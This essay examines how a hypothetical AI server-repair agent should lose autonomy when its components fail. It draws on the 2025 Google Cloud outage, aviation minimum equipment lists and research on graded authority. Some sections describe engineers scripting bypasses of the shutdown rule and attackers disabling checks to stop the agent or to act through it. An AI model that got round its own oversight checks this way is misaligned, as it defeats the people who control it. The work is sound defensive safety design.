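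Google Cloud had a long outage on 12 June 2025 because of one of its own checks. A program called Service Control reads the rules on how customers may use Google's services, including quotas on how much each can use. Google added a new quota check to this program on 29 May, according to its incident report, which Ventrata, a Google customer, reprinted on its status page. The check had a bug, but the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so releasing it region by region didn't reveal the problem.

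That policy change came two weeks later, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control then read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region, according to the report quoted in Willison (2025).

Customers' programs could keep running, but many customers could not make changes. BTW Media notes that the failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, but requests to many services returned errors. These included services that manage permissions, storage and the distribution of network traffic. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), the incident lasted almost seven and a half hours, and Google posted its first public notice 55 minutes after it began.

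Google's logging service was among those affected. If the repair agent's log store and web servers had both run on Google Cloud, the all-healthy rule could have taken away the agent's permission to act just as requests to the services its servers relied on began to fail. Many repairs would have been impossible anyway. For example, an agent can't start a replacement server if Google's systems reject the request. Of the incidents that occur while autonomy is off, only those the agent could have fixed should therefore count as harm from the rule.

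In its report, Google committed to splitting Service Control into separate parts and making them fail open. This is a sensible choice for quotas. Let f be the share of requests that a working check would refuse, B the harm from wrongly allowing one of them, and C the cost of wrongly refusing a legitimate one. While the check is unavailable, letting everything through does less harm if

fB < (1 − f)C

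Suppose one request in 1,000 exceeds its quota, allowing such a request costs Google $10, and refusing a legitimate request costs a customer $1. Failing open then costs one cent per request on average, and failing closed costs almost a dollar. For a check that protects passwords, wrongly allowing a request might cost $100,000. Failing open would then cost $100 per request, so the check should fail closed.

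The calculation changes, as it did for the reviewing model, if an attacker breaks the check on purpose. If the check would have refused half of all requests during the attack, failing open on quotas would cost $5 per request and failing closed only 50 cents. A check that can safely fail open during an accidental outage may therefore need a time limit on staying open, or a crude local limit to replace it.

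The repair agent's checks also differ in this respect.

| Check before an action | If the check is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would a temporary extra server exceed the monthly budget? | Fail open | One extra server costs little before morning |
| Is an engineer already working on this server? | Fail closed | The agent and the engineer could undo each other's work |
| Does a recent backup exist, so that old files can go? | Fail closed | Nobody can restore deleted files without one |
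| Did this instruction come from an authorized person? | Fail closed | An attacker could break the check to give orders |

For some checks, a third option is to reuse the last valid answer for a limited time. Service Control could have kept applying the previous quotas when it read a policy with blank fields. This works for facts that change slowly, such as a budget, but not for whether an engineer is working on a server right now.

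### When people weaken the rule

People who work with a system that stops too often may find ways to make it stop less often. Uber's engineers, for example, added a one-second braking delay, which investigators documented after the Tempe crash. The delay guarded against false alarms, but it also applied when the danger was real.

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo explained that it had introduced confirmation requests out of caution in the early days of its service. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo was openly revising its own check rather than bypassing it, and 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence in favour of the change. But Waymo's account doesn't include how often remote workers answered a confirmation request by telling a car to wait. If they almost never did, the requests caused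 delays for little benefit, but if they did so in one case out of 50, removing the requests could be dangerous.

People outside the company improvise too. According to GSMinfo, police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it call the company's support staff. This is harmless, but it shows how quickly people who have to deal with stopped machines learn how to get them moving.

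False alarms would make engineers very tempted to bypass the rule for the repair agent. If the paging channel really fails once a month, eleven false alarms a day amount to about 330 for each real failure. An engineer who has restored the agent by hand a few dozen times after false alarms will probably write a script to do it automatically. The script would also restore the agent after a real failure, so the rule would no longer keep the agent off when paging is broken.

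Engineers may override a strict rule so often that a looser one protects the company better. For example, if a strict rule detects every dangerous failure but engineers override it 60% of the time, it stops the agent in 40% of dangerous cases. A looser rule that detects 80% of dangerous failures, and that engineers override 10% of the time, stops the agent in 72%. Operators don't know the override rates in advance, but they can record every override and treat a rising number as a sign that the rule or its health checks need fixing.

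A health check can get stuck on "unhealthy" and keep autonomy switched off while servers are failing, so providing an official override is safer than forbidding overrides altogether. The override should require a named engineer, cover one component and expire after an hour. An engineer with that option has less reason to write a script that bypasses the check, and the time limit prevents a forgotten override from staying in force for months.

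### When attackers use the rule

The rule also gives an attacker a way to switch autonomy off. To stop the repair agent, an attacker doesn't have to break into the agent, because breaking any one of its components is enough. Under the literal reading, the cost of an attack is the cost of breaking the cheapest component. Under the functional reading, the attacker has to break every component that can do some particular job. If c stands for the cost of breaking each component, an attack on an agent with two paging services costs

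literal reading: min(c_M, c_P1, c_P2, c_L)

functional reading: min(c_M, c_P1 + c_P2, c_L)

where min means the smallest of the values listed. Suppose it costs $50,000 to disrupt the model, $500 to block the first paging service, $800 to block the second and $2,000 to fill the log store's disk. Stopping the agent costs $500 under the literal reading and $1,300 under the functional one. A third paging service that cost $1,000 to block would raise the paging total to $2,300, and the log store would become the cheapest target at $2,000. The sums assume that the attacker has to break each service separately, so they don't apply if cutting one network cable disables them all.

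An attacker can also time failures to happen while autonomy is off. When failures are accidental, the share of incidents that occur during those periods depends on how strongly failures cluster. An attacker who blocks the paging service before crashing the web servers ensures that every crash happens while the agent is off and the engineer can't be paged.

Robotaxis face a simpler version of this, because anyone can step in front of one. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) describes a couple on a motorcycle who swerved in front of a driverless cab in central China and forced it to brake hard, though it isn't clear from the report that they meant to. According to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026), a vandalism incident in San Francisco left a Waymo passenger helpless and in serious danger. Designers can give passengers a quick way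 to reach a person who can watch what is happening and call the police, but they can't let the car drive at people who block it.

The repair agent's operator has more options. Failing open would prevent an attacker from stopping the agent, but it would also let the attacker act through the agent with fewer safeguards, which is usually worse. Under the functional reading, spares that don't share a network or a supplier make the attack harder. If the agent can still make simple, reversible repairs when one component fails, an attacker also gains less by disabling that component. The operator should treat an unexplained stop as a possible attack until someone has checked. The outside service that monitors the agent's test pages should be able to phone security staff as well as the engineer on call.

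## One switch or several levels of autonomy

Letting the repair agent continue to make simple, reversible repairs after one component fails would avoid many of these drawbacks. But the operator would have to replace the single switch with several levels of autonomy and decide in advance what the agent may do at each level.

This is graded degradation. Each action has its own list of the functions it depends on, f₁ to fₙ, and the agent may take the action only if all of them are healthy:

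A(action) = f₁ ∧ f₂ ∧ … ∧ fₙ

The all-healthy rule is the special case in which every action's list of required components includes every component in the system. The choice between the two designs therefore depends on whether anyone can draw up shorter lists that are correct.

### The case for one switch

Twenty components that can each work or fail have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Testing each one for a minute would take about two years, and the software would change long before the tests finished. With one switch, the agent responds the same way to every combination except the one in which everything works, so the operator has a single fallback to test and can test it thoroughly.

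A single fallback also gets used regularly. An agent with twenty components that are each available 99.9% of the time would use it for about 174 hours a year, so engineers would soon discover any problems with it. If the agent has many levels of reduced autonomy, some of them might run for the first time during a real incident.

One switch is also easier for people to understand. A paged engineer needs to know only whether the agent is acting. With several levels, the engineer has to know which actions the agent may still take, and might go back to sleep expecting a restart that the agent is no longer allowed to perform.

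These advantages depend on a fallback that is safe in every situation. Stopping is safe for the repair agent if someone attends to the servers in time, but it was not safe for the robotaxis that stopped in the middle lane of a fast road in Wuhan. If no single response is safe everywhere, the designers need more than one anyway.

### What one failure suggests about others

Another argument for one switch is that a visible failure is evidence of hidden ones. Suppose the agent's data is corrupt 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that a fifth of logging failures have a cause, such as a failing disk, that corrupts the agent's data as well. When the log store fails, the chance that the data is corrupt becomes

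0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.2008

or about 20%, roughly 200 times the usual figure. A restart doesn't need the log store, but it does need correct data.

If corrupt data makes the agent's diagnosis wrong half the time, and the diagnosis is otherwise wrong 2% of the time, the overall error rate is about 12%. Under the earlier cost figures, repairing is worse than waiting when the error rate is above 10%, so the agent should stop.

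Checking the data directly can change whether a restart is acceptable. Suppose comparing the two memory readings for the web server detects 90% of corruption cases. If the readings agree, the chance of corruption falls from 20% to about 2.5% and the error rate to about 3%, which is low enough for a restart. The second reading has to come from a source the failing disk can't affect.

Linked failures can look unrelated, as they did before a Spanair MD-82 crashed in Madrid on 20 August 2008. According to Lacagnina (2012), the crew broke off their first departure because an air temperature probe was reading much too high. They taxied out again after an hour's delay, skipped checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The take-off warning system failed to alert them. The aircraft stalled shortly after take-off, and 154 of the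 172 people on board died.

The probe's heater had been running on the ground, although it was meant to work only in the air. The take-off warning was meant to work only on the ground. SKYbrary's *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* explains that both depended on the same relay, which sensed whether the aircraft was on the ground. A relay stuck in its "airborne" position could turn the heater on and the warning off. Investigators found many earlier cases across the world fleet in which a failed take-off warning was linked to a similar heater fault. They could not reliably establish why the warning failed in Madrid, so the relay is a plausible but unproven explanation.

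A rule requiring every component to be healthy would have kept the aircraft at the gate until someone repaired the heater fault. With a separate list of required components for each action, the result would have depended on whether whoever wrote the list knew about the relay.

### The case for levels

Restarting a web server and deleting a database depend on different functions, and they can do very different amounts of harm. A failure that makes the deletion too risky may hardly affect the restart. A single switch has to be strict enough for the most dangerous action the agent can take, so it also blocks the safer ones.

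Researchers already classify agents by how much harm their permissions allow. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that help run networks and cloud services, and arrange them on a ladder with four rungs. An agent on the lowest rung only searches and summarizes. Above that are agents that diagnose faults, then agents that propose changes and carry out a few approved kinds. An agent on the top rung acts continuously within narrow limits. Each rung k has a contract:

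C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

Here T is the set of tools the agent may use, R the evidence it must collect, G the checks it cannot bypass, U the procedure for introducing, undoing and recording changes, and B the limits on cost, time and risk.

People assign these rungs in advance. An operator could also use them after a failure, by moving the agent down to the highest rung whose contract it still meets. For example, if the backup system fails, the agent may be unable to show that it could undo a configuration change, as the third rung requires, but it could still diagnose faults on the second rung.

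Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that make changes. This is a reason to withdraw the power to make changes before the power to read and diagnose. But the contract is a proposed template, and the survey does not claim that anyone has built or tested all of it at every level of autonomy.

### Four actions and four failures

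The table applies graded degradation to the repair agent. It covers the loss of four functions: choosing a repair, reviewing that choice, notifying people and keeping a log. "Delete data" means removing old customer files to free up space, not clearing temporary files that no program needs.

| Action | Acting model lost | Reviewer lost | Paging lost | Log store lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read measurements | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue and save locally |
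| Propose a repair | Send the readings alone | Continue, marked as unreviewed | Prepare it for the morning | Continue and keep a copy |
| Restart one server | Only under a tested fixed rule | Only if code confirms that it is recoverable | Once, then wait | Continue with a local record |
| Delete data | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Collecting measurements changes nothing on the servers, and the engineer will need them whatever has failed. Ordinary code can collect them without the acting model or the reviewer's approval. They will be ready when the engineer arrives even if paging is down, and the agent can keep a night's worth on its own disk if the log store is down. This row covers only figures such as memory use and traffic. Reading customer records would need a separate row because it could disclose private information.

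Proposing a repair is almost as safe, because an engineer decides whether to carry it out. If the acting model is down, there is no diagnosis, so the agent should send the readings without guessing at a cause. If the reviewer is down, the agent can still propose a repair, but the engineer has to know that nothing else has checked it. If paging is down, nobody will read the proposal until morning, so it should include the time of the readings, because a diagnosis made at 3:00 may be out of date by 8:00. If the log store is down, the agent should keep a copy, because an engineer who later has to reverse the change will need the old settings.

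Restarting a server is recoverable if the server has saved its data and a second one can carry the traffic. Each cell in this row has a different justification:

- If the acting model is lost, a fixed rule can still order a restart, provided that its author has tested it and code can confirm those two conditions.
- If the reviewer is lost, the acting model can still diagnose the fault. The same code limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis, and the agent can page an engineer if the restart goes badly.
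- If paging is lost, the reviewer can still block a bad choice. On the earlier figures, one repair cost less than waiting and repeated repairs cost more, so the agent gets one attempt.
- If the log store is lost, a local record is good enough for a restart. The agent should first compare its readings with a second source, because the logging failure may mean that its data is corrupt.

Deleting data needs all four functions. A fixed rule may allow the deletion of a file that someone still needs, and a reviewer is most valuable for catching this kind of error. If paging is down, nobody can interrupt a deletion that is going wrong. If the log store is down, engineers may not know what to restore, and an attacker may have disabled it for that reason. Delaying a deletion until morning usually does little harm.

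The last row matches the all-healthy rule, and the first two rows come close because the rule lets the agent keep reading and reporting as far as it can. The two designs therefore differ mainly in the four cells for restarting a server. If restarts make up most of the agent's repairs, those cells account for most of the rule's disadvantage.

### When two functions fail at once

Each cell in the table assumes that the other three functions still work. The agent may restart a server when the reviewer is down partly because it can still page an engineer, and when paging is down partly because the reviewer still works. If both are down, neither reason applies, and combining the two cells would wrongly allow one restart without review or a page to an engineer.

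A simple solution is to use the table when one function is lost and to stop all repairs when more than one is. Applying the same rule to components also answers much of the argument about untestable combinations. If each of twenty components is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is down for 174 hours a year, and two or more are down together for less than two of those hours. The operator could test the twenty single failures and use one switch to stop all repairs in the other 1,048,555 combinations.

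Real failures cluster, so the agent would be stopped for more than two hours a year. But when several components fail together, they probably share a cause, and hidden failures are also most likely then.

### Minimum equipment lists

Airlines use a compromise of this kind, the minimum equipment list, which permits an aircraft to fly with particular equipment broken under specified conditions. SKYbrary's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)* (2025) explains that the organization responsible for an aircraft's design establishes a master list for each type. Each airline then prepares its own list, which must be at least as strict. According to AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists*, the US aviation authority began allowing airlines to use such lists in the mid-1950s so that they could keep carrying paying passengers until they could make repairs.

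For each item, the master list gives the number installed, the number required and a category that sets the time limit for repair, as EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) specifies for European aircraft. The list also marks items for which the crew must follow a special procedure. AviationHunt's *The Definitive Guide to the Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* gives the usual limits as three days for category B, ten for category C and 120 for category D. Each item in category A has its own limit.

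The time limits matter because the remaining equipment can fail too. Suppose the repair agent has two paging services and one has just failed. If the other fails once every 30 days on average, it has about a 10% chance of failing within three days and a 28% chance within ten. Under the functional reading of the all-healthy rule, the agent could run on its last paging service indefinitely. A time limit lets the agent continue for a while but gives the company a reason to repair the failed service.

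A list for the repair agent might look like this, with illustrative values:

| Item | Installed | Required for restarts | Condition if one is broken | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paging service | 2 | 1 | Test the other service every minute | 3 days |
| Reviewer | 1 | 0 | Code confirms that the restart is recoverable | 12 hours |
| Central log store | 1 | 0 | Record each restart locally first | 12 hours |
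| Source of memory readings | 2 | 2 | No restarts | No grace period |

An equipment list lets engineers who know the aircraft work out, before anything fails, whether it is safe to fly without an item and what the crew must do instead. The staff at the gate then only have to apply the result, rather than assess the danger themselves under pressure to depart.

But CARC's *AC MEL MMEL*, guidance from Jordan's aviation regulator, accepts that a master list prepared in advance cannot include every combination of broken items and that many will probably be missing. NATA's *Aircraft Maintenance & System Technology Committee Best Practices* (2024), from a US trade association, warns that the operator must still determine that the aircraft is safe to fly with the broken items, and adds that deactivating one broken system should not make other equipment work less well. The repair agent has nobody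 to judge whether a combination is safe at night, so it should treat any combination missing from its list as a reason to stop.

Staff also have to identify the fault correctly. EASA's *ED Decision 2020/012/R* (2020) counts an item as inoperative if it does not achieve its purpose or does not work consistently within its approved limits. It warns that a computer's fault message does not necessarily mean the item is inoperative. Before the Madrid accident, staff released the aircraft after misapplying its equipment list, although SKYbrary notes that investigators could not link this to the accident. A heater that runs when it should be off has a different fault from one that does not run at all, and an aircraft may be safe to fly with one of these faults but not the other.

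Airline staff apply the list while the aircraft is parked, so refusing permission to fly usually causes a delay or a cancelled flight at worst. The repair agent may lose a component in the middle of a job, so code has to apply the agent's list within seconds.

### Authority that depends on evidence

Equipment lists deal with broken equipment, but an agent can also become unsafe while everything works. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's authority should depend on whether the evidence for trusting it still holds. The design works in five steps:

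1. The system collects evidence, such as test results, and keeps only what is both valid and applicable. A result that is genuine and up to date can still be inapplicable if conditions now differ from those in the test.
2. The remaining evidence supports claims, such as the claim that the agent can trade safely on its own.
3. A policy turns the supported claims into the agent's current authority: what it may do, up to what value and with how much human approval. This authority can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organization the agent works for.
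4. Whenever the authority changes, its version number, called an epoch, goes up by one.
5. Each approved action carries the epoch in which the system approved it. A gateway rejects the action if that epoch is no longer current.

Shajari tested a prototype on a simulated trading agent with a ceiling of $30,000. Under normal market conditions, the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. The market then moved into a state that the agent's tests had not covered. The test results were still valid, but they didn't apply to this state, so they no longer supported the claim that the agent could trade safely. The limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated orders, which needed a person's approval. The epoch rose from 1 to 2. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority under epoch 3.

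In a separate test, the system approved an order under epoch 1, and then the agent's authority shrank, which raised the epoch to 2. The gateway rejected the old order without contacting the simulated broker. Without this check, an order approved in a calm market could wait in a queue and go through during a crash.

An epoch serves the same purpose as the repair agent's numbered permission periods described earlier, but it changes whenever authority changes, not only when permission returns. In the prototype, one epoch number covers everything the agent may do. If the repair agent used this scheme, losing permission to delete data would also invalidate a restart that was waiting to run, and the agent would have to request approval again.

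The all-healthy rule would have let the trading agent continue, because none of its components had failed. Suppose the repair agent has handled 150 replayed incidents without a harmful choice, and the company then moves its servers to a new operating system. The agent's components may all be healthy too, but the old incidents are now much weaker evidence that it will choose well.

How much authority an agent gets depends on the policy as well as the evidence. In another of Shajari's tests, two policies received the same facts after the market changed. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the tolerant one let the agent keep trading live up to $5,000. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and careful evidence may not help if the policy is careless.

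Little evidence supports the design so far. Shajari, the paper's only author, developed the prototype and its tests in the same project and has applied for patents on related ideas. The experiments cover one simulated domain. They feed each change directly to the software, so they don't measure how long a real monitor would take to detect a market disruption. During that delay, the old epoch would stay current and the gateway would keep accepting orders.

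Even with a fast monitor, the agent's authority could change just after the gateway had sent an order, and the order would still go through unless the broker also checked the epoch. An attacker could also make the agent lose its authority repeatedly by producing misleading evidence. Shajari acknowledges these problems and has not yet compared the design with other well-built systems that recheck permissions continuously.

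### A safe set of actions chosen in advance

A simpler design keeps a short list of actions that are safe without a particular component. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, proposes this for AI agents that manage data centres, optical networks and power supplies. Normally, a detailed simulation of the equipment, called a digital twin, tests every action before the agents carry it out. If the simulation goes down, the agents may take only actions from a set that the operator defines when installing the system and reviews periodically. None of these actions may increase power use, move computing work between machines or change network routes. All other actions wait until the simulation returns.

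The simulation does a similar job to the repair agent's reviewer. Cruzes's fallback resembles the degraded mode that NIST allows when logging fails. The fallback preserves more autonomy than Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated refusals.

An action can meet Cruzes's three conditions and still be unsafe. Switching off a cooling pump, for example, uses less power, moves no computing work and changes no network route, but it could overheat the servers. A list of specific permitted actions would be safer than a list of forbidden effects, because designers will overlook some harmful effects. Saltzer and Schroeder gave much the same reason for refusing access by default.

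This design responds differently to other failures. If a measurement is missing, the system uses a forecast if the value changes slowly, or a cautious estimate if it affects safety. If neither is possible, it postpones the decisions that depend on the measurement. If the agents lose contact with the program that coordinates them, each one stays at the last arrangement that worked for all of them. This prevents conflicting changes, but, as with the half-replaced web server, the arrangement may become unsafe as demand changes.

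Cruzes argues that a system that cannot behave safely without every component is unsuitable for this kind of infrastructure. The all-healthy rule can avoid this objection because it requires every component only for autonomous action, not for safety. But the objection applies where stopping is dangerous, for instance if the agents control cooling and the servers are already getting hotter.

### Choosing between the designs

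Four conditions do most to determine which design is better.

| Condition | Favours one switch | Favours levels |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Mistakes are permanent | Tested methods can undo most actions |
| Cost of waiting | People can take over before serious harm | Serious harm occurs before anyone can respond |
| Number of components | Few, so stops are rare | Many, so something is often broken |
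| Quality of the fallback | Stopping is safe at any moment | Stopping can do harm, and a tested reduced mode exists |

Designers can often decide how much autonomy to allow for a single action by considering whether it can be undone. A disclosed password can't be made secret again, but a mistaken restart wastes only a few minutes if a second server is ready.

Serious harm from waiting does not by itself justify several levels of autonomy, because the failure may also have made acting more dangerous. For example, an agent whose readings conflict should not restart something at random, even if a server problem is losing the company money every minute.

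Having many components makes stops more common, which favors several levels, and makes combinations of failures harder to test, which favors one switch. A system can get most of the benefit of both designs by using levels for single failures and one switch for everything else, as long as failures usually happen one at a time.

The quality of the fallback matters most for moving machines. A robotaxi needs at least two levels, one for pulling over and one for stopping immediately, and its designers have to test both.

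Levels also take time to design, test and maintain, which may not be worth it for a small system. Suppose the repair agent handles three incidents a night and saves the company $267 each time it acts instead of waiting. With three components that are each down 0.1% of the time, the all-healthy rule would cost about $880 a year in missed repairs, which would pay for only a day or so of an engineer's time. With twenty such components, the cost would be about $6,000. If incidents were also ten times as frequent while something was broken, it would be nearly $50,000. Levels could not recover all of that, because the agent would still have to stop when several components failed together.

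Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) suggest a useful minimum standard in *Assured Autonomy*. In their design, autonomy expands only when each property that safety depends on has a measurable signal, a prepared response and someone responsible for handling problems. An operator who cannot provide all three for a reduced level of autonomy should switch autonomy off instead.

The operator of the repair agent should probably begin with one switch and record every stop for a few months. Those records would show which components fail alone, which fail together and how many repairs the agent missed. If most stops came from the log store failing alone, the operator could test that one cell of the table and let the agent restart servers while keeping a local record. The agent would still delete data only when every component was healthy.
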